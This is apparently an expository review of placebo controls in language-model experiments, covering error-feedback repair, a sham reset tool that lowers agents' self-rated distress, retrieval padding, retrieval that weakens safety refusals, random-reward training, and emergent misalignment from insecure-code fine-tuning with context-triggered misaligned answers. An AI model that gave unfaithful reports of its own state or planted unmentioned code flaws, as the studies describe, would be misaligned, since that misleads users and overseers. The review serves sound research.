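İşcan's decision rule, fixed in advance, required real errors to outperform first the baseline and then their placebos. With the prompt, the model had to solve at least 3 more tasks than at baseline and at least 5 more than with each placebo. With the true adapter, it had to solve at least 4 more than in each of the adapter's two comparisons.

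The prompt with real errors passed the first gate with the minimum margin of 3 tasks. It failed the second because the content-free message led to more solved tasks, and errors from another task led to only two fewer. The rule therefore attributes the prompt's gain to form. The true adapter passed neither gate, so it has no gain to explain.

The label "form" applies only if there was a gain, and the evidence for one is weak. Real errors and the baseline differed on only 7 tasks, and chance alone would produce a lead of 3 or more in about 23 per cent of such cases. The content-free message led the baseline by 5 tasks, but İşcan acknowledges that the study did not establish that form caused this. İşcan calls the baseline intervention-free, but it was the same controller in its pretrained state, without updates during the run.

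The July result does not contradict the content effect found in June. The June advantage of 5.2 percentage points would amount to about 2 tasks out of 40, but the second gate required 5 tasks, so the experiment could confirm only an effect more than twice as large as the earlier one. The paired comparison of real errors with the content-free message is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 17 points to an advantage of about 7.

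The comparison of the two adapters is weaker still, because they differed on only four tasks. Even if the true adapter had done better on all four, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.0625, above the usual threshold. The scrambled adapter is also a mismatched placebo, meaning that it keeps real errors and their usual frequencies but changes which tasks they are paired with. A tie with it would show that the pairing did not matter, but the model might still have learned something from the errors themselves.

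In all three weight conditions, the first two attempts were blind, and the prompts for the third and fourth included the model's previous failed program and its actual errors. The experiment therefore tested whether training on errors adds anything to ordinary feedback. Of the 26 successes, 20 came in the blind attempts. This does not show that the feedback was useless, because only the harder, unsolved tasks were left for the later attempts.

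İşcan found that switching off the true adapter changed the model's output, so the adapter had some effect. Both adapters fitted their training data almost perfectly, but the 1,964 examples came from only 236 tasks, so the adapters may have memorised them without learning anything that transfers. The study does not distinguish this explanation from others, such as an adapter with too little capacity.

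İşcan limits the conclusions to small models, Python tasks and one prompt layout, and states that the study did not test equivalence. Larger models might make better use of an error message. The July results also rest on public tests alone, because the plan reserved the hidden tests for conditions that passed both gates. This matters because in the June study, fresh attempts beat the prompt with real errors by 42 pairs to 35 on the public tests, but both counts fell to 26 when the hidden tests were applied. Neither study has made its data or preregistration records public, so outside researchers cannot readily check the analysis against the plan.

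The placebos also needed checking. In a pilot for the July study, the content-free message accidentally omitted the task description as well as the errors. Almost any feedback would have looked useful compared with that placebo. İşcan found and corrected the fault before the main run.

### A reset tool that resets nothing

Tests can check whether a repaired program works, but many of an agent's statements about itself, such as that it is stuck or confident, can't be checked this way. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, used a sham tool to find out what such statements depend on. The study's premise is that an agent's report about its situation should stay the same when only the surrounding wording changes and the situation does not.

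The agents had to submit data that would pass validation, but the system rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. The agents did not know the task was impossible. With every tool call, they also had to describe their current state in words and rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as output and assumes nothing about whether the agents feel anything.

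In the main condition, agents could also call a reset tool. According to its description, the tool cleared internal caches, restored a neutral processing state and was suitable for "elevated processing strain or resistance". It only returned a message that the system was back at baseline. A control group instead had a neutral tool, which returned a message that all services were running normally.

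Szeider tested four leading commercial models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) and ran each model ten times in each condition. Across 283 uses of the sham tool, the rating fell by an average of 1.17 points (interval 0.95 to 1.39) from the call that used the tool to the next call, even though the task remained impossible.

The sham tool differed from the neutral one in having soothing wording in both its description and its response. To separate the effects of the two, one further condition used this wording only in the description and another used it only in the response. A third kept it in both places but added an instruction to ignore such wording.

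| Change in rating after using the tool | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham tool | −0.38 | −1.48 | −1.52 | −1.38 |
| Soothing description only | −0.49 | −1.14 | −1.65 | −1.59 |
| Soothing response only | 0.00 | −0.90 | −1.61 | −0.63 |
| Sham tool with instruction to ignore wording | −0.48 | tool not used | −2.41 | −1.12 |
| Neutral tool | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.57 |

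Ratings fell more after the sham tool than after the neutral tool in every model, by 0.87 points overall, though the difference was not significant for GPT-5.1. Its ratings were already low, averaging 2.08 when it called the sham tool, so they had little room to fall.

The soothing description alone reproduced the full effect, and Szeider concludes that it is the main cause. For Gemini, however, the description and the response each had about the same effect as both together, so their effects were far from additive. The plainer replacement texts also still presented the tool as a reset, with the description offering "a fresh start" and the response stating that the processing state had been reset. No condition combined the two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the soothing language from that of the bare idea of a reset.

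The instruction to ignore the wording described it as "cosmetic" and told models to base their ratings only on task outcomes. Gemini and Grok still reported clear relief. One unusual run makes the Gemini figure uncertain, and a simple average over all uses gives −1.71. Claude Opus 4.5 never called the tool in its ten runs under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 called it too rarely for a useful estimate. The Gemini and Grok results count against the simplest explanation, that models rate themselves lower because they follow the tool's description as an instruction.

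The models also chose when to use the tool, which is a more difficult problem. If they called it when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. Szeider replies that the models chose when to use the neutral tool too. This is only a partial answer, because the sham tool's description recommended it for moments of strain and the neutral tool's did not. A model that had decided to ask for a reset might also give a high rating in the same call to fit that decision.

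Comparing whole sessions avoids this difficulty, since the experimenter decided which tool was available in each run. In all four models, average ratings were lower with the sham tool than with the neutral one (3.01 against 3.65 for Claude Opus 4.5). The comparison is less clear for Grok, which made 32 per cent of its calls to the sham tool but only 10 per cent to the neutral one, so a smaller share of its calls could end in rejection in the sham-tool sessions. Triggering the tool at random moments would give a cleaner estimate of its immediate effect.

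### What shams reveal about self-reports

İşcan's content-free message looks like feedback but contains no information. Szeider's sham tool has the full wording of a real tool but not its function. The sham tool would be a matched placebo in a study of whether resets help agents. But Szeider tests whether the wording changes the ratings, so the soothing wording is the treatment and the neutral tool is the placebo.

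The repair experiments did not collect models' explanations of their own success, but they show how to check such explanations. Suppose a model fixes a program and writes that the error message revealed the bug. If a content-free message leads to just as many successes, the explanation has little support. In the June study, real errors did better than the placebo when the prompt contained both the failed program and the errors, so the explanation would have been more credible in that condition. A model's written critique cannot replace this check. İşcan points out that the critique may be just more text from the same model, whereas a failed test comes from running the program.

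The ratings in the sham-tool experiment can be interpreted in two ways. The model may have produced a lower number only because relief was the natural continuation of a story about a reset, in which case nothing relevant changed inside it and the report was unfaithful. Or the description may have changed how the model processed the task, and the rating accurately reflected that change. Szeider compares this second possibility to a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain. The patient's report can be true because expecting relief can reduce the pain itself.

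The second interpretation is somewhat more plausible because the prompt asked the models about their current processing state, not their progress on the task. A person who takes a break from an impossible task may truthfully report less strain, so a lower rating need not be an error. Telling the models to rate only task outcomes removed this ambiguity, and the ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell. For those two models, this is strong evidence that such ratings are a poor guide to progress, even when the prompt asks about progress.

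Szeider concludes that researchers cannot decide between the two interpretations from behaviour alone. They would need a measure of the model's state that does not depend on its own rating, such as one based on its activations. They would have to identify a state that affects the model's behaviour as well as its ratings, and show that the sham tool alters it. Showing that the activations changed would not be enough, since any new text changes them.

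Developers can use the same kind of test without settling that question. Szeider suggests it for agents whose self-reported confidence determines what happens next, such as whether a person reviews their work. The developer inserts a message falsely saying that a calibration is complete, then measures whether the agent's confidence rises. If confidence rises while accuracy stays the same, the developer should not rely on it to decide which work needs review.

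## Placebo conditions for retrieved text

Software adds other kinds of text to a model's input besides error messages. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents that a search program has found. Retrieval changes several things at once, so better answers don't by themselves show that the documents supplied facts the model lacked. Each of the other changes needs its own control.

| What retrieval changes | Control |
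|---|---|
| The prompt grows longer | Padding with spaces or unrelated text |
| The question moves | The same padding in a different place |
| The prompt contains more documents | Several copies of the right document |
| The model is told that it has evidence | Documents shuffled between questions |
| The evidence may be right | Relevant-looking documents from another case |

These controls overlap. For example, shuffled documents also lengthen the prompt, so an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of merely claiming to have evidence should compare them with padding of the same length.

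### Padding and the cost of length

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split each task into evidence and a question and inserted filler between them. They use "retrieval" to mean a model's ability to find and recite text already in its prompt. They padded 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to 30,000 tokens with unrelated essays. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could still recite the evidence word for word in 970 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 per cent.

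The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces, which usually did less harm. They then prevented the model from attending to the filler. With 30,000 filler tokens blocked, Llama's MMLU score still fell from 62.8 to 41.7 per cent.

Blocked filler still puts distance between the evidence and the question. In another test, Du and colleagues moved the spaces to the start of the prompt, so the question directly followed the evidence. Accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for a Mistral model. The models could attend to the spaces in this test, so neither test isolates length perfectly. However, the losses with blocked filler cannot be due to distraction, nor the losses in this test to distance.

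Three commercial models were mostly more robust. GPT-4o added up variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini 2.0 did better on school mathematics with 30,000 spaces than without. But a Claude model's score on MMLU fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long inputs.

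If added length lowers a model's score, retrieved documents look less useful than they are. Suppose their length lowers the score by 5 points and their information raises it by 15. If the two effects are additive, a comparison with a baseline without retrieved text shows a gain of only 10 points.

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy: the model recites the evidence, then answers from a new, shorter prompt. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler essays, this raised the Mistral model's score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. It also raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent when there was no filler, so part of the gain probably comes from the recitation rather than the shorter prompt.

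### Five copies of the right document

Padding shows the effect of extra text with no useful content. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, instead lengthened the prompt by repeating the right document. They asked four models 2,391 factual questions and compared one copy of a Wikipedia page containing the answer, five copies of that page, and five different pages found by a search program. If none of the five pages found contained the answer, they replaced the fifth with one that did. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

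| Documents supplied | Qwen 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 51.7 | 47.5 |
| One copy of the right page | 87.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Five copies of the right page | 87.7 | 84.4 | 80.8 |
| Search results, including a right page | 81.3 | 80.0 | 73.9 |

Search results raised Qwen's accuracy by 41.3 points over no documents. Providing one right page raised it by 47.6 points, adding four more copies of that page raised it by another 0.1, and replacing those four copies with other pages lowered it by 6.4. The same replacement lowered Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points and Mistral-Nemo's by 6.9. The fourth model, Gemma 3, scored 85.7 per cent with five copies of the right page and 80.6 per cent with the search results.

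Only Mistral-Nemo lost accuracy from the extra copies. Length alone may still harm the other models, since the copies changed length and repetition together. The copies also put the answer in five places, including one near the question, which may have offset any harm from length. Some of the loss from the search results may come from the position of the right page, which was often fifth.

Ross and colleagues also kept the search results fixed and rewrote them in 13 ways. One method deleted about half the words and left incoherent text, but the answer remained in 98.5 per cent of the right pages, and Qwen's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Two other methods cut the pages to less than 4 per cent of their length. One selected snippets by matching keywords, which kept the answer in 52.8 per cent of the right pages, and Qwen scored 60.7 per cent. The other used summaries by a model with 70 billion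 parameters, which kept the answer in 95.2 per cent, and Qwen scored 80.8 per cent.

Ross and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on whether the answer survives the rewriting, and much less on wording, layout or length. They acknowledge that they did not vary survival independently of the rewriting method. The comparison of short texts has a further weakness, because the larger model read the question before writing its summary and may have done part of Qwen's task by picking out the answer.

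### Random documents as filler

Ross and colleagues recount an early result from *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) suggesting that adding random passages could improve a model's answers. Passages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer made them worse.

The warning about relevant-looking passages has held up better than the claim that random ones help. In 2025, Amiraz and colleagues developed a measure of how distracting a passage is. The warning also fits the drop of 4 to 7 points in all four models when other search results replaced copies of the right page. By contrast, the unrelated essays in Du and colleagues' experiment lowered the accuracy of both small models. That experiment did not repeat the original set-up, so random passages may still help some models with some prompts, but developers should not count on it.

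Random documents can also serve as a placebo for a training method. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on invented facts. A model might learn that X contains Y and later have to complete the reverse statement, that Y is a subset of X. Without retrieval, the models almost never completed reversals left out of training. When the context included a document with the original fact, along with some irrelevant documents, the models usually succeeded.

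In one control, models that received only irrelevant documents completed none of the reversals and did slightly worse on facts in their original order. In another, training on larger batches of text without retrieval did not help either. The benefit therefore required a relevant document, and neither varied contexts nor more training text could replace it.

When Lampinen and colleagues removed training examples that stated a fact and its reverse together, models completed only about 12 per cent of the reversals, even when given the right document. Apparently, the models first had to learn how to use such a document.

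The irrelevant documents appeared in both training and testing, so nothing in training would have taught those models to use retrieved text. The placebo therefore tests the training method as a whole. It does not show what would happen if a developer gave irrelevant documents to a model that had already learned to rely on relevant ones.

### Headings from other documents

A similar attribution problem can arise during search, before any model writes an answer. Many search programs convert each passage and each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Developers often put the document's title and section headings in front of a passage before converting it. Any added text changes the embedding, so better search results do not prove that the meaning of the headings helped.

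Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tested this with a placebo. They used 200 Wikipedia articles with 951 questions and 1,585 research papers with 4,303 questions. A language model divided each document into sections and wrote headings for them without access to the original headings. The researchers then put either the passage's true path of title and headings or a placebo path in front of each passage. The placebo path came from another document and had the same format and depth as the true path and a similar length. They scored searches from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those that placed new evidence near the top of the first ten results.

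| Text in front of each passage | Wikipedia articles | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Path from another document | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| True path | 0.413 | 0.125 |

The true paths beat the shuffled ones by 0.0099 on Wikipedia (interval 0.0024 to 0.0173) and by 0.0161 on the research papers (0.0114 to 0.0207). Without the placebo, Kuehlkamp and colleagues would have known only that true paths beat no path by about 0.01, not whether the headings helped through their meaning or only by adding text that shifted the embeddings. The shuffled paths also added text and shifted the embeddings but brought no gain.

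Shuffled paths give a passage the title of another document, which is false information, although Kuehlkamp and colleagues describe these paths as semantically null. The false title may pull the embedding towards the wrong topic. This makes the shuffled paths a mismatched placebo, because harm from the false titles could hide a benefit from added text. On the research papers, about half of the 0.0161 difference arises because the shuffled paths did worse than no path. A path of generic words such as "document" and "section" would be closer to a matched placebo.

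The gain is also small. Without headings, dividing the documents at section boundaries instead of into fixed-length passages raised the score by 0.041 on Wikipedia and 0.019 on the research papers. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested only the search, so the effect of the headings on a model's answers remains unknown.

### X-ray reports from the wrong patient

False information did much more damage in an experiment on medical images. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) asked a general-purpose model to write reports on 100 chest X-rays. In one condition, a search program found the three most similar X-rays from other patients and supplied their reports. In another, the researchers supplied reports whose findings conflicted with the patient's. They scored the model's reports by clinical F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented findings.

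| Reports supplied | Clinical F1 | Output shares a finding with them | Output takes an unsupported finding from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | not applicable | not applicable |
| From similar X-rays | 0.402 | 91% | 76% |
| Chosen to conflict | 0.043 | 100% | 98% |

An unsupported finding is one that appears in the supplied reports but not in the patient's own report. Model outputs would contain some of these by chance, since three reports mention many conditions. To estimate how often, Idoko and colleagues compared outputs written without retrieval to the reports the model would have received. Only 18 per cent of these outputs contained a finding that was in those reports but not in the patient's own.

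The model also copied wording from the supplied reports. With reports from similar X-rays, 95 per cent of its outputs contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a supplied report but not in the patient's own. With conflicting reports, all of its outputs did. Some of the copied passages described other patients' medical devices or past operations.

If we treated the conflicting reports as a matched placebo, the content effect would be 0.359 and the form effect −0.158, which would suggest that the mere presence of reports makes the model worse. But the researchers chose these reports because they were wrong for the patient, and the model copied from them. The fall from 0.201 to 0.043 therefore measures the harm of false evidence. The content effect would include that harm, just as comparing a drug with a poison would measure the poison's harm as well as the drug's benefit.

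A neutral control is hard to find for this task. Reports from random patients would be fairer, since some would agree with the X-ray by chance. But even a report on a healthy chest contains a claim the model could copy. The best placebo may be a report of the usual length, with the usual headings, that describes only how the X-ray was taken.

The conflicting reports are more useful for testing what happens when a search fails. Ordinary searches often failed in part. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled disease, the search results included at least one report of an abnormal chest. Idoko and colleagues suggest that the search program responds mainly to anatomy and to how the image was taken. The program's similarity score also did not predict which reports would lead to unsupported findings, so a developer could not solve the problem just by discarding the less similar reports.

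Copying might also explain why relevant reports doubled the F1 score. In 55 of the 100 cases, the supplied reports shared at least one disease with the patient, so copying would sometimes have produced a correct finding. Comparing the model with a program that copies findings from the reports without using the X-ray, like the label-copying program used to test worked examples, would show whether the model did more than copy.

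### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that even documents from a reputable source made most of the 11 models they tested less safe. They asked 5,592 harmful questions with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

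Harmful information in the documents explains only a small part of this rise. 5.3 per cent of the document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. With the remaining sets, Llama's rate was still 7.9 per cent. The model sometimes used harmless facts in harmful ways or added information of its own, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents.

This design separates the effect of harmful documents from that of harmless ones, but not the effect of a harmless document's content from that of having any document at all. An and colleagues tested random documents only on harmless questions, to find out how much the models relied on the text. They also found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs tended to increase unsafe answers, but adding paragraphs increased both the length of the text and the amount of relevant content.

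The instruction also changed. The prompt without documents limited models to their own knowledge, and the prompt with documents limited them to the documents. A third prompt, which allowed both, produced nearly the same rate of unsafe answers as the documents-only prompt. But every prompt with documents still required the model to work with them. An and colleagues suspect that this task differs from the situations covered by safety training. If so, random documents with the same instruction might also make a model less safe.

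Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, likewise attributed the loss of safety to the "mere presence" of retrieved text. One Qwen model refused 96 per cent of the requests in a harmfulness test when it had no retrieval, but only 68 per cent when it could search Wikipedia. Broader access, especially to the open web, tended to reduce refusals further, but the depth and accuracy of the search made little difference. Better documents therefore did not restore safety, but testing whether mere presence is the cause requires documents with no relevant content.

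*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) included such documents. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with documents containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model gave the correct, potentially harmful answer.

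| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three other models separately judged whether each response was unsafe, and the majority verdict was used. Every tested model gave the most unsafe responses when the documents included the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. A long prompt full of documents was therefore not enough to make these models less safe.

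With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many unsafe responses as without documents, or fewer. Phi gave slightly more, and Qwen gave clearly more, although Qwen's percentage of correct answers hardly changed. In one case, Qwen's response stated that the documents lacked the requested information, then gave harmful advice that did not come from them. With random documents, its response ended after stating that the information was missing.

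The random documents gave the models a new reason not to answer, so they were not a neutral placebo. Models more often replied that the documents lacked the information, where before they might have refused because the request was harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that such replies should not count as true safety. They could even hide a weakening of safety, since a model that has become more willing to help with harmful requests cannot do so if it answers only from documents about gardening. A better test would provide random documents and explicitly permit the model to use its own knowledge.

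Differences in the questions may partly explain why harmless documents had a smaller effect in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study than in the one by An and colleagues. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts from Wikipedia, so a model could easily detect that the answer was missing. Many of An and colleagues' requests were for guides or speeches, which a model can write from general knowledge. The two studies also used different models and judges.

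Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) add evidence in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that the topic of retrieved text matters. They gave eight models harmful requests with web pages that ranged from warnings to instructions. Even pages that opposed the request raised harmful compliance by an average of 25 per cent over no page. The prompts with pages also told the model to base its response on those pages, so part of this rise may come from that direction. But the effect was strongest when the page was relevant to the request, which the presence of a page alone would not explain.

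The way a page reached the model also affected how harmful its answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, harmfulness averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page and answered the harmful request in one step, and 2.44 when it fetched the page before receiving the request. The page's content was identical in both cases, so the gap must come from the order of events or the wording of the prompts.

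## Placebo conditions for safety training and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the training examples are unrelated to it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) taught a model to refuse harmful requests and then trained it further on 7,473 school mathematics problems. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 60.6 to 16.2 per cent.

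Side effects like this make the model before training a poor comparison. Suppose a developer mixes safety examples into the mathematics problems and the refusal rate stays at 60.6 per cent. The safety examples seem to have achieved nothing if the developer compares the result with the earlier model, but a comparison with a model trained on the mathematics alone shows that they prevented a fall of 44 points. Using the earlier model can also make safety examples look more effective than they are, because further training may make answers longer, more formal or more hesitant regardless of the examples' content, and any of these changes might improve a safety score.

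A training placebo gives the model the same kind and amount of training, but without the component thought to change its behaviour. The main candidate designs hold different things fixed.

| Placebo | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled pairs | The inputs, the outputs and the amount of training | The match between input and output |
| Neutral data of equal size | The amount and format of the training | The subject under test |
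| Random rewards | The problems and the training algorithm | The link between reward and correctness |
| Same answers, different stated purpose | The answers | The apparent reason for giving them |

İşcan's scrambled adapter belongs in the first row. Neutral data are easy to find but can still affect behaviour, as the mathematics problems did, so it is safer to try several neutral sets on different subjects.

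Zhang and colleagues also used a placebo that trained the model to answer every harmful request with the same fluent but unrelated sentence. The model learned this sentence about as fast as a fixed refusal. In both cases, its output matched the target almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps, even on harmful requests left out of training. Learning a refusal quickly is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about harm beyond which requests should get the stock reply.

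Training experiments also need more than one run per condition, because a second run with a different random seed may produce a different model.

### Mathematics scores after random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes rewarded attempts more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. If scores rise, the obvious explanation is that the model learned from the rewards which reasoning leads to correct answers.

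In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the correct rewards with worse ones. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had specialised for mathematics. Before training, it scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
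| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

If the coin-flip reward is the placebo, correct rewards have a content effect of 7.7 points and a form effect of 21.4 points. When Shao and colleagues set the chance of a random reward to zero, the score did not change, because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward between attempts.

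Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0 per cent, gained 15.5 points from correct rewards but did not benefit from random ones. Llama models improved only slightly or got worse with random rewards. A researcher who tested only OLMo would have concluded that training with uninformative rewards has no effect.

Random rewards are an imperfect placebo for correct ones. When a model's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, correct rewards give the algorithm nothing to learn from, but rewards assigned by coin flip almost always differ between attempts. The two conditions also become less alike during training, because each model learns from its own attempts.

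### Competing explanations for the gain

Rewards assigned by coin flip should not, on average, push a model in any particular direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of all attempts at a problem from each attempt's reward, so a random reward is as likely to lower the probability of an attempt as to raise it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move the probability of each token in one round of updates.

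*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with a limit of 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, the rule blocks pushes further away and allows pushes back. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction applies. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

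Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6 per cent.

To test whether the code itself helped, Shao and colleagues forced models to begin each answer by announcing a Python solution. Without any training, the Qwen model's score rose by 15.0 points and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 21.6. This is good evidence that writing code helps the Qwen model and hurts Llama, but it does not fully explain the gains from training. When the researchers rewarded particular wrong answers only if they contained no code, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before.

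The evidence for clipping is weaker. Random rewards did not reproduce the gain in the main runs without clipping, but further runs with other random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the direct effect of clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. They argue that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, which does not by itself make them more accurate.

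Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it completed the wording exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained and tested models on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

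The completions are strong evidence that test problems had leaked into the training data (contamination). The arithmetic experiment is harder to interpret, because it changed the kind of problem, the training set and the reward scale as well as the novelty of the questions. The habits that random rewards strengthen may be less useful in long calculations. Still, Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 2025 mathematics contest written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

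Part of the gain may have nothing to do with mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and found that most had understated the scores of the untrained models. Better prompts and answer parsing could therefore produce some of the improvement without training. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of the Qwen model's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it had before training when no chat template was used. Shao and colleagues could, in some cases, raise the untrained model's score substantially just by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt.

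Memorisation cannot easily explain every result, since Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a partly trained version of OLMo-2 received coin-flip rewards for responding to strings of random tokens. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. The effect of random rewards may therefore depend less on the model family than on what the model can already do and what the prompt brings out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

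Whatever the cause, comparing only with the untrained model would credit correct rewards with 29.1 points instead of 7.7. But 7.7 may be too low, because random and correct rewards can bring out the same habit, and subtracting the gain from random rewards then removes a benefit that correct rewards could have produced alone. As the Qwen model continued training on correct rewards, its use of code fell again while its answers without code became more accurate, which suggests that it was also learning something else. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include spurious rewards as a control and test several model families.

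### The same insecure code for a different purpose

Fine-tuning on example answers allows another kind of control, which keeps the answers the same but changes the reason for giving them. Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment.

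*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one of the training examples, in which a user asks for a script that fetches alerts only from approved web addresses. The answer checks addresses against a pattern containing an unescaped dot, which matches any character, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a similar address with a hyphen in place of the dot. The answer does not mention this flaw.

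Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which keeps the programming format but removes the flaws. This is the natural placebo for testing whether the flaws cause misalignment. In another dataset, they kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. That dataset is the better placebo for testing whether the apparent intent to harm the user causes misalignment, because it removes the intent while preserving the flaws.

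Models trained with the class request did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data. They also gave misaligned answers to a small fraction of unrelated questions when a system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The class request had apparently made some of the misalignment depend on context instead of preventing it.

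*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with diluted data. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. With a system prompt that resembled the coding examples, the rate rose with the share of insecure code. A control group may therefore look safe only because the test lacks the cue that triggers misaligned answers. Each group needs testing with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble its training data.

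The class request also adds text to every example. A stricter design would add a condition that replaces the request with an equally long but irrelevant remark, such as that the user is working on a train. If the remark also kept misalignment out of ordinary conversations, the class request might work by marking the training examples as different from everything else, regardless of its stated purpose.

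### Control prompts for inoculation

Inoculation prompting uses the effect of the class request as a training method. Developers add an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and leave it out when the model is in use. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training does less to make it more common in general.

Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same title, includes a small experiment with harmless traits. The training answers were both playful and brief, and brevity was the unwanted trait. The model picked up both traits when the training prompts were neutral, but when they asked for brief answers, it became almost as playful and hardly any briefer. The researchers also tried prompts that asked for playfulness instead, which act as a mismatched placebo because they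 give a real instruction about the wrong trait.

They measured eight traits, and how strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training helped predict how much it would suppress that trait during training. If the effect came merely from adding an instruction, it would not follow this pattern. Adding a neutral instruction of the same length to every training prompt would still help estimate how much the extra text contributes.

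Some inoculation prompts may be close to placebos. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused. After trying ten rewordings of one prompt, the researchers settled on an instruction to play a "villainous and wicked advisor", which worked better. If an inoculation prompt has no effect on training, the experimenter needs to know whether the prompt elicited the behaviour.

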